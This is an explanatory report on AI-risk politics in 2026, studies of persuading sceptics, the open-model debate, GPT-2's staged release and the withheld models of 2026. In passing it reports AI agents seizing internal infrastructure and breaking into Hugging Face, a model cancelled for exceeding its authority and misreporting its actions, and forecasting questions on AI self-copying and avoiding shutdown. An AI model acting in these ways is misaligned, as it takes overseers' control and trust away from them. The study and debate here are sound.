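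Others on the left believed Coxon. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, published by the progressive news site Common Dreams, Queally (2026) wrote that workers in the industry "legitimately fear" what they are building. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and proposed a ban on superintelligence. Democrats in Congress answered Trump's posts by demanding legislation. Dismissing the danger as hype therefore remained one opinion among several on the left, whereas on the right the president himself had called it a hoax.

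### Republicans who disagree

Even so, not all Republicans followed Trump. Boudreaux (2026), in *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*, reported that some Republicans in Congress were following his lead. But more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

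Distrust of technology companies is common among Republicans and can lead them to either accept or reject AI-safety warnings. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found Republicans who trusted the technology but distrusted the largest AI companies so much that they saw the warnings as a money grab. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, usually a firm ally of the president, distrusts AI itself. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), citing Politico, reports that his populist campaign against AI has exposed a split in the party. Campaign spending has not always followed that split. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

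The administration was divided too. On the morning after Trump's posts, Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) described a quiet disagreement among officials over whether to rein in AI. A month later, the government's new AI task force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on the risks of AI in hacking, biology and the control of models. It assigned Emil Michael, who had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian, to set up a system for reporting AI incidents.

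## Do arguments and evidence change sceptics' minds?

Whether new incident reports persuade officials like Emil Michael will depend on why they dismissed the warnings. In the most thorough study of sceptics so far, two months of paid discussion with worried experts hardly changed the sceptics' estimates of the risk. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more, and focus groups in 2026 responded similarly. No published study seems to compare the effect of a warning from an AI company with that of the same warning from a government or a university.

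### Two months of argument

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. AI specialists thought extinction from AI much more likely than the "superforecasters" did (people with exceptional forecasting records), and neither side persuaded the other. Critics suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments for AI risk. The institute therefore brought two small groups together for longer in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

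The study's organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists they expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Both groups debated in an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

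| Median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were reacting to the newly released GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not explain the gap either, since by the end each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group put them. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at most economically useful mental work by 2100. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived.

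Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as the loss of half the population, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance.

These sceptics did not reject AI-safety arguments outright. One of them said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. So two people can agree to test a model even if their estimates of the risk differ a hundredfold. But people who agree to 80 hours of reading and discussion are unusually willing to listen, so the study is poor evidence of how people who refuse to read the arguments would respond.

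### What the sceptics said would move them

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might change people's minds, nearly all of which would have to happen by 2030. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what chance of existential catastrophe they would give if it happened. The table shows the median answers to six of these questions.

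| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
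| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 19% | 0.20% | 33% | 26% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 0.10% | 80% | 21% |

The evaluators' finding would raise the sceptics' median estimate tenfold. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to this question would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average, mainly because the sceptics thought a positive finding so unlikely. In general, someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that raises it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

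For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the researchers changed their minds, the concerned group's estimate would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' estimate would stay the same. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants trusted their peers to change their minds only for good reasons, but they could not rule out simple conformity.

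### How the questions have turned out

Most of the questions remain open until 2030. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 settled one of the listed mathematical problems, although a panel would still have to agree that AI supplied the key steps. This is the most spectacular result on the list so far, but the sceptics said in 2023 that such a result would barely affect their view of extinction risk, and they thought it more likely to happen than the concerned group did. Someone who is still unworried about extinction after the proof is therefore not necessarily ignoring evidence.

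AI forecasters are now nearly as accurate as the best humans, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). The question about copying, resources and shutdown is harder to judge. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that OpenAI's agents took over some of the company's internal infrastructure weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. This resembles gathering resources, but the question requires evaluators to find all three abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues also predicted that a worried person would imagine an alarming version of such an event, while a sceptic would assume that it met the definition only on a technicality. LeCun replied that the agents did what people had asked of them, which fits this prediction whether or not he is right.

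The 2022 tournament offers a better test of the sceptics' judgment, because 38 of its questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found specialists and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Both groups expected too little progress in AI, and the superforecasters made the larger error, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute noted that specialists had given chances of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that models later reached in three standard tests. Superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and specialists had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

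These errors give sceptics a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. They had spread their 30% chance of a very bad outcome over a thousand years, so earlier arrival should move some of that chance into this century. The timing is less relevant to their argument that killing everyone is difficult.

### The objections researchers raised in interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Gates released the first of the conversations in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022). Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. In the invitation, Gates asked about AI's benefits and risks but did not mention AI safety, so it was less likely to attract only people who were already worried. But few people replied,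 which Gates thought biased the sample towards friendly people.

Gates began the conversations with easy questions about the researcher's work, as in *Interview with David Duvenaud*. Gates then asked when AI might become generally capable and presented two arguments. The first was that designers will struggle to make a very capable system do exactly what they intend, and the second was instrumental convergence, which would give most systems a reason to avoid being switched off. Most interviewees had not thought much about what AI might be like in fifty years, so Gates was often recording a first reaction.

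Researchers were divided on both arguments, according to the *"AI Risk Discussions" website*, which presents and analyses 83 of the transcripts. Common objections were that ordinary engineering would solve the problem, that people have conflicting goals too, and that nobody would give a machine such a badly designed objective. Others expected human supervision to prevent trouble, or said developers would test systems before using them. A researcher who relies on this last objection has a strong reason to support testing before release, because the objection fails if companies skip the tests.

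Field cites earlier work showing that machine-learning researchers preferred technical, less philosophical material by other machine-learning researchers. But people can like a text without changing their minds, and Field's own reading experiment found no clear effect.

### Messages and messengers

Short arguments have small and rather erratic effects on the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a 2024 poll of about 570 Americans, which it calls "small and scrappy". People estimated the risk of extinction or severe loss of power, read one of eleven short texts and estimated the risk again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rose by about 1.3%. In an earlier round, the texts came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them.

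Readers rated a decoy text about AI in music production the third most compelling of the eleven, so their ratings are a poor guide to which arguments work. The text that appealed to expert opinion did worst at raising estimates of extinction risk, but it mentioned a 5% chance and the average reader had started at 24%. Some readers may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure, which would show trust in experts.

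Longer exposure may have a larger effect. The speaker at the Harvard event was Nate Soares, president of an AI safety institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The moderator raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate of existential risk from AI among 89 attendees rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. Soares co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group, and some attendees may have given the answer they thought he wanted.

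The research firm Engagious came closest to testing company warnings. It played scripts to groups of liberals and conservatives, who turned a dial to show their reactions. In July 2026, participants heard that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this "fairly convincing" but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard about, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

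This suggests that an actual incident persuades people whom executives cannot. But Engagious published no sample sizes or effect sizes, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. It also never played the same warning from a different speaker, so the conservatives may have been objecting to the prediction rather than to the three men. They accepted specific rules, such as government tests of AI systems, more readily than "more regulation". In the first round, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

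An experiment in China has a better design for comparing messengers. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, showed 635 adults a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post came from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies, and described either a visible or an invisible risk. Each source had about 106 participants, enough to detect a moderate difference but not a small one. Zhang has released the raw answers, but the accompanying description gives no effect sizes.

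### Three explanations of stubborn disagreement

Different starting assumptions can keep people in disagreement even if they respond to evidence correctly. Suppose a finding is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, which the table of company warnings illustrated, a sceptic who started at 0.1% should move to about 1%, while a worried person who started at 25% should move to about 77%, which leaves them further apart. Three independent findings of this strength would bring the sceptic to 50%. If this explanation is right, sceptics will move in the right direction whoever reports the finding, but one finding will rarely convert them. The 2023 sceptics' answers fit this pattern well.

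If distrust of the messenger is the cause, the same finding should have a much larger effect when it comes from someone with no stake in it, or when people can check it themselves. The Engagious groups are weak evidence for this. Distrust poorly explains the 2023 result, since seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and only one was dissatisfied.

If group loyalty shapes people's views, they will change their minds when their friends or leaders do, with or without new evidence. They will also resist even a finding they could check if accepting it would set them against their own side. Participants in 2023 gave weight to their peers' opinions, which could reflect loyalty or respect for their peers' judgment. In March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues wrote that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. Trump's "hoax" posts six months later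 provided a test. If his supporters became less worried that week, when nothing had happened to make AI safer, loyalty would be the best explanation. Only a survey that questioned the same people before and after the posts could show this, but concern still crossed party lines in the October poll, which suggests that any such effect was limited.

### People who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had long expected machines to take far longer to rival human thought, said the same year that their progress had overturned some of his core beliefs. Both men were responding to what AI systems could do. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Hinton says that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had also come to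 recognise the danger. These cases show that experienced people can change their minds, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens, because famous people who hear the arguments and keep their views rarely make the news.

Sam Altman moved in the other direction between 2015 and 2023, by which time he had a product to sell. Most safety advocates have been harder to reassure. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete's author then interviewed 20 people who study or promote AI safety. Most expected dangerous systems slightly later than before, but they remained just as committed to the cause.

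A critic could call this a refusal to learn from evidence. Stuart Russell answered that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that AGI would deserve urgent work even if it were 30 years away. Those positions are consistent, and the results of 2026 have made Sacks's verdict look premature. But advocates who say that a delay should not reassure anyone should be able to say what would. The concerned participants in 2023 did so. Their median estimate would fall to 2% if most people who had studied the alignment problem carefully agreed on a theoretical solution.

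## Why do supporters of open models object to holding models back?

Many supporters of open models agree that AI can do serious harm. They object to holding models back because outsiders who cannot examine a model have to take its maker's word about it, and because secrecy leaves a powerful technology with a few companies. They also argue that a delay achieves little if somebody else soon publishes an equally capable model. These arguments are strong for most models, but weaker for one that would give attackers new capabilities, because nobody can recall published weights.

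### The norm of open publication

AI researchers have long published their programs along with their papers. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, draws on 42 interviews with people in the field to explain why. Conferences accept papers on scientific merit, and other researchers may then use the ideas as they like if they cite the paper. To check a result or build on it, they often need the trained model too. Researchers usually share a model by putting it on a public website, where anyone can download it. Shevlane writes that AI systems travel the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people first treat them as scientific knowledge and only later as machines that might be hazardous.

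*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) details the benefits of open models. Scientists can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire the models they host. Auditors and journalists can look for faults that the developer missed. People who disagree with a company about what its model should refuse can change the model. Small firms can build products without training their own model. Training Meta's Llama 2 would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices for rented computers.

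Kapoor and colleagues also admit that open models have limits. Researchers cannot tell from the weights what data a model learned from, so they may find a bias without being able to trace it. Open models also do little to reduce the dominance of the few companies that make AI chips. The paper's 25 authors include staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, which have an interest in open models. That is a reason to discount their enthusiasm a little, though readers can check most of these benefits themselves.

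The non-profit Mozilla made this case in a political statement in October 2023, the day before the British government's summit on AI safety. The signatories, who included Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, granted that people could abuse open models, but argued that people could abuse closed ones too and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. This is often true of ordinary software, because users want flaws repaired, but it is less true when the flaw is that a model will help with a crime, because the criminal would have to install the safeguard.

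OpenAI began with a similar view. In 2015, Elon Musk, one of its founders, said the best defence against AI misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Four years later, the company became the first prominent laboratory to withhold a language model for safety reasons.

### What OpenAI withheld in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in an Andean valley, GPT-2 wrote several more paragraphs of the news story, in which a biologist from the University of La Paz explored the valley. It usually took a few tries to get a sample this good.

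OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the larger versions. It feared people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others, or fill social media with fake posts and spam. It called the decision an "experiment", said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to give the field more time to discuss how to publish such models.

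According to Shevlane's interviews, OpenAI also had motives that had little to do with GPT-2 itself. A senior employee described withholding the model as partly "a symbolic thing". AI was improving quickly, and the employee thought researchers should change their publishing habits before the change became urgent. The staff had also noticed Google researchers writing about the prospect of generating realistic articles, and wanted to frame the subject first. Showing that GPT-2 was harmless would have answered only part of OpenAI's case. But withholding a model for practice does harm if the public takes it as a sign of real danger and listens less carefully to the next warning.

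In May, OpenAI announced that it would publish the four versions in stages. The table includes scores from a Cornell University survey that asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions. Parameters are the model's weights. OpenAI mistakenly gave slightly lower counts for the two smaller models in its early announcements.

| Size of GPT-2 | Released in 2019 | Credibility of its text (out of 10) |
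|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | February | not given |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

### "Too dangerous to make public"

OpenAI had briefed selected journalists on condition that they publish nothing before the announcement. *Wired* called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the *Guardian* told readers to "brace for the robot apocalypse". The Next Web suggested a less dramatic headline, saying that OpenAI had improved its model for generating text.

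Many researchers suspected that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 for publicity. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in a blog post reproduced by Zeus News that GPT-2 was good work, but that dozens of laboratories might produce something similar within a month or two. He thought OpenAI's fears might be genuine, but called the announcement a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, another researcher, accused the company of using the danger as clickbait. OpenAI was also turning from a non-profit into a company that could raise capital, which gave the suspicion some basis. Other researchers, according to MIT Technology Review, considered the decision a smart precaution.

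Shevlane explains why such suspicion is hard to avoid. A laboratory that warns of a new danger also implies that it has built something new, and researchers compete for that kind of credit. Colleagues who think the laboratory is taking too much credit will resist the warning as well.

Whether GPT-2 was a big advance depended on the test. One researcher joked that it had beaten the record on a test using Wikipedia articles by 0.8, "so it's dangerous now". GPT-2 scored 17.48 and the previous best model 18.3 on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, pointed to LAMBADA, a test where a model has to follow a long passage to guess its last word. GPT-2 cut the record on that test from 99 to 8.6. People score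 between 1 and 2.

Both sides agreed that GPT-2's method was not new. Howard replied in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that this did not matter to the public, who cared about what the model could do. Every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching an earlier system's output in 2016 for a single plausible sentence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought the "too dangerous" headline overwrought, but said that comparing an old text generator with GPT-2 was like comparing a dripping tap with Niagara Falls.

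Academics had the more practical complaint that journalists could try the full model before they could. EFF, an American digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without evidence, and wanted it to give academics the full model. In May, OpenAI began sharing the larger versions with outside researchers under contract, but by August it had named only four partner institutions. Researchers who depend on a company for access may also hesitate to publish results that embarrass it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access, which would remove that pressure.

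Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, made the fullest case for release in *OpenAI*, The Gradient's open letter to the company. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that society has to restrict access to an engineered virus because knowing about it does not stop it from infecting anyone. But a faked photograph loses most of its power once people know how easy it is to make one, so the best protection against deception is to spread the technology widely.

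Zelikman answered that people use photographs mostly to support what they say in words, and communicate nearly everything in words. If a program can write thousands of different comments in favour of a policy, readers who know this still cannot tell which comments are real. They may stop trusting anyone, which also damages public debate. He expected somebody to copy GPT-2 within months anyway, but valued the decision to hold it back as practice on a case where little was at stake.

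These critics were mostly arguing about GPT-2 itself. Zhang accepted secrecy for sufficiently destructive technology and would have accepted a short delay for GPT-2 if OpenAI had set a release date. Some of Shevlane's interviewees went much further. A senior researcher at a large company could not imagine building a model that was harmful on balance, because knowledge was good for the world. A professor said that people can misuse any technology, even a pen, by stabbing someone in the eye, and denied that a bomb was better suited to misuse than a pen. These views come close to rejecting safety arguments outright, because they leave no test result that could justify holding a model back.

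### How quickly others copied it

Howard estimated that training a copy would take a month and cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that allowing for mistakes. He pointed out that a foreign government could easily afford this to influence an election, while many small groups that wanted to study or counter such a campaign could not. Withholding the model would therefore do least to stop the most serious attackers. He remained undecided about release, because it would bring misuse sooner, but withholding the model would leave people with weaker defences.

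At the end of May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a similar model built to write fake news. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team had found OpenAI's terms of access too restrictive for its research, so it built its own system. It also adapted Grover to detect fakes, and its lead author argued that not releasing such models was the biggest danger, since researchers would then have no defense when an attacker built one. He held back the largest version at first, but emailed it to researchers after looking up their names on Google.

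In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announced that he had copied GPT-2 and would publish the result. He distrusted OpenAI, which he saw as a big organisation hoarding information. OpenAI's staff phoned him to explain how propagandists might use the model, but they did not convince him. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of superintelligent AI, argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that AI researchers should get used to letting a colleague take time over a release, because later systems would be more dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once. His *Addendum* reported that his copy was much worse than the original anyway, with a score of 109 on the LAMBADA benchmark.

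Two students at Brown University went ahead in August and published the weights of a model about as good as the largest GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to copy. They had used about $500,000 worth of computing time, most of it on training runs they did not need, and Aaron Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for less than $10,000. The copy of GPT-2's training data they built for the project was still getting nearly 500,000 downloads a month four years later, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). This is good evidence that open work can be useful to many people besides its makers.

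The software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. Several of these projects had free or subsidised computing from Google. Gokaslan believed Google wanted to show off its chips, which competed with Nvidia's. If so, the rivalry helped undo a safety measure that neither company had publicly opposed.

Other companies cooperated. Hugging Face said it would not publish a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought the risk of fake news was overstated, but it also held back its largest model out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the risk. Nvidia published the code for a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 but withheld the weights. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that kept comparable models away from malicious users for about four to seven months.

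### What the absence of visible misuse proves

OpenAI reviewed the experiment after six months and updated its report in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe monitoring websites and forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They saw people discuss misusing GPT-2, but found no direct misuse and only a few explicit plans. The people discussing it had little technical skill, and their interest had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted the discussion, so the warning may itself have attracted people who wanted to misuse the model. They could not see what skilled criminals or governments were doing, though they knew several governments had experimented with language models.

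The outside partners' experiments were less reassuring. According to OpenAI, 72% of readers in one Cornell study found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. However, a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute further trained GPT-2 on the writings of four ideological groups, including white supremacists and jihadists, and it learned to produce propaganda for each.

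By November, OpenAI could detect the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy, but a detector that accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose machines write 10,000 of a million posts, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both machine-written and human-written posts. It flags 9,500 machine-written posts but also 49,500 written by people, so 84% of the posts it flags were written by people.

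When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, it said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Critics could say that GPT-2 had never been dangerous, and defenders could say that the delay had worked. We would expect little harm in either case, so the lack of evidence of misuse barely helps to decide between them. Suppose the chance of seeing no misuse was 95% if GPT-2 was never dangerous and 90% if the delay worked. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance that GPT-2 was never dangerous at 51%.

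The autumn of 2019 is a slightly better test. After the Brown students published their copy in August, anyone could get such a model despite OpenAI's delay. If people were going to use it right away to spread convincing lies on a large scale, some sign should have appeared before November, and OpenAI saw none. This is evidence against the fear of immediate, large-scale abuse by unskilled people, but it covers less than three months and only the misuse that OpenAI could observe.

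The GPT-2 case is more informative about cooperation. One laboratory could persuade some competitors to wait, but it could not stop students with access to cheap computing. The case is much less informative about a model that can break into computers, because such a model can do damage whether or not its victims know it exists.

Looking back, Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy work in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, warned against using "imagined future risks" to justify present policy and against granting governments powers they will not give back (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still stood by OpenAI's original call for governments to monitor AI's effects on society.

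### Marginal risk

Much of the argument about GPT-2 was really about its marginal risk, or how much its release would add to existing dangers. Kapoor and colleagues later turned this idea into a procedure with six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
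5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied a risk-assessment framework to seven studies of the dangers of open models and found only one complete. The paper adds that an incomplete study may still be right, but cannot on its own show that open models increase the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology, differed from one danger to another. Facts about pandemic pathogens were already online, and two studies had found that language models gave people no significant advantage over an internet search. Kapoor and colleagues also knew of no attacker who had used an open model to automate the search for software flaws. But anyone with a laptop could adapt an open image model to make fake sexual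 images of a particular person, and people were already doing this to real victims. Marginal risk can therefore be an argument against a release as well as for one.

The early 2024 assessment of software flaws is a poor guide to releases in 2026. It was based on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically, but a closed model has since found hundreds of flaws in Firefox. That result does not show how well open models can do the same.

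Marginal risk can reverse the result of the delay calculation, in which testing had an expected benefit of $100 million and a cost of $50 million. If there is an 80% chance that an equal model will appear elsewhere anyway, only a fifth of the benefit, $20 million, depends on this developer. That is less than the cost of the delay, so the developer should release. At a 50% chance, the delay would break even.

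However, the same reasoning may apply to the cost. If the $50 million is mostly benefits the public would miss during the delay, an equal model from someone else would supply 80% of those too. The cost would then fall to $10 million, and the delay would be worthwhile after all. If the $50 million is mostly the company's own lost revenue, the cost does not fall, and the company has a stronger reason to release the model than the public has to want it released.

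It also matters when the other model arrives. The copies of GPT-2 came after several months, and time was what OpenAI had wanted.

The argument that "someone else will do it" gets weaker when everyone uses it. If two developers have the same dangerous model and each publishes because it expects the other to, both predictions come true. A PhD student who expected his research to be harmful told Shevlane that someone else would do it if he did not. Comparing each release only with the previous one can also mislead people. If ten successive models each raise the existing risk by 5%, each increase looks small, but together they raise it by 63%.

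### What cannot be undone

The strongest reply to supporters of open models is that a developer can't withdraw published weights if releasing them proves to be a mistake. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has an unexpected ability that could do $1 billion of harm. A company that hosts the model might notice after the first $100 million and switch it off. If it has published the weights, the other $900 million of harm may follow. At a 5% chance, that extra harm averages $45 million, and a developer should count it as a cost of open release even if its best estimate of the marginal risk is low.

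Kapoor and colleagues accept that nobody can revoke existing copies. They also say their procedure covers only known dangers and does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, so it cannot be used to decide whether to release a model. But they warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since users can get round a hosted model's safeguards too. Secret weights can also leak. Solaiman reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer began offering hosted access.

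By November 2026, people on both sides supported the marginal-risk test. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of a safety organisation and of a company that publishes open models, agree that an open model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. They complain that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available. They add that a comparison on the day of release is not enough, and give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model whose better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get past its safeguards. They want developers to decide in advance what changes would trigger a new comparison, and to reserve the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

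That last rule could miss a dangerous case. If every hosted model refuses to help a criminal, the criminal gains nothing from those models being more capable. An open model somewhat behind them may still be the best tool the criminal can use without supervision, so it is fairer to compare a new release with what people can already download or get a hosted model to do. By that comparison, a release can carry a high marginal risk even if more capable models already exist.

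Companies have also given supporters of open models reasons to suspect that safety is a pretext. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications", as VentureBeat reported. Outsiders could not tell how much of the secrecy each reason explained. The fixed release date Zhang suggested would have made it harder to turn a temporary precaution into a permanent commercial advantage, but it would have applied whatever the tests found. A company could instead commit to a deadline for either publishing the model or showing independent testers why it should not be published.

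## How were the withheld models of 2026 received?

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a new model in 2026, citing safety. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority and honestly reporting what it had done. Many critics dismissed Anthropic's decision as publicity, or as cover for a shortage of computers. The experts who commented on OpenAI's decision mostly welcomed it but objected that a company had made it alone. Later tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploiting flaws. It is still unclear whether it was much better than earlier models at finding them, and the critics were right that Anthropic had published too little to show this.

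### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's hacking skills came from general training in coding, reasoning and acting independently, not from training for security work. In about a month of testing, Anthropic said, the model found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other programs. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines over a network. Because 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, a criminal with a similar model could have found and used them.

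Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and dozens of other organisations so they could repair their software first. It offered them $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source programs. Landolt and colleagues model this kind of head start for defenders.

The main evidence was Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 244-page account of the model and its test results. The model scored 83% on a benchmark of exploiting known flaws, compared with 67% for the two-months-older Claude Opus 4.6. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier writes that the model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. Outsiders could check the few flaws that Anthropic described once they had been fixed. For the rest, they had to rely on Anthropic,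 its roughly 50 partners and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says the institute had early access.

### What the first critics wanted to see

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. In comments republished by the institute, she pointed out that Anthropic had not given a false-positive rate or compared the model with existing security tools. If a tool reports 1,000 flaws and 900 of them aren't real, engineers may waste more time on it than they save. And if older tools would have found the same flaws, the new model adds little risk. Khlaaf added that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image while making it harder for independent experts to check its claims. Ajder, another commentator in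 the same article, found the claims "substantial" and did not see the restriction as "security theatre".

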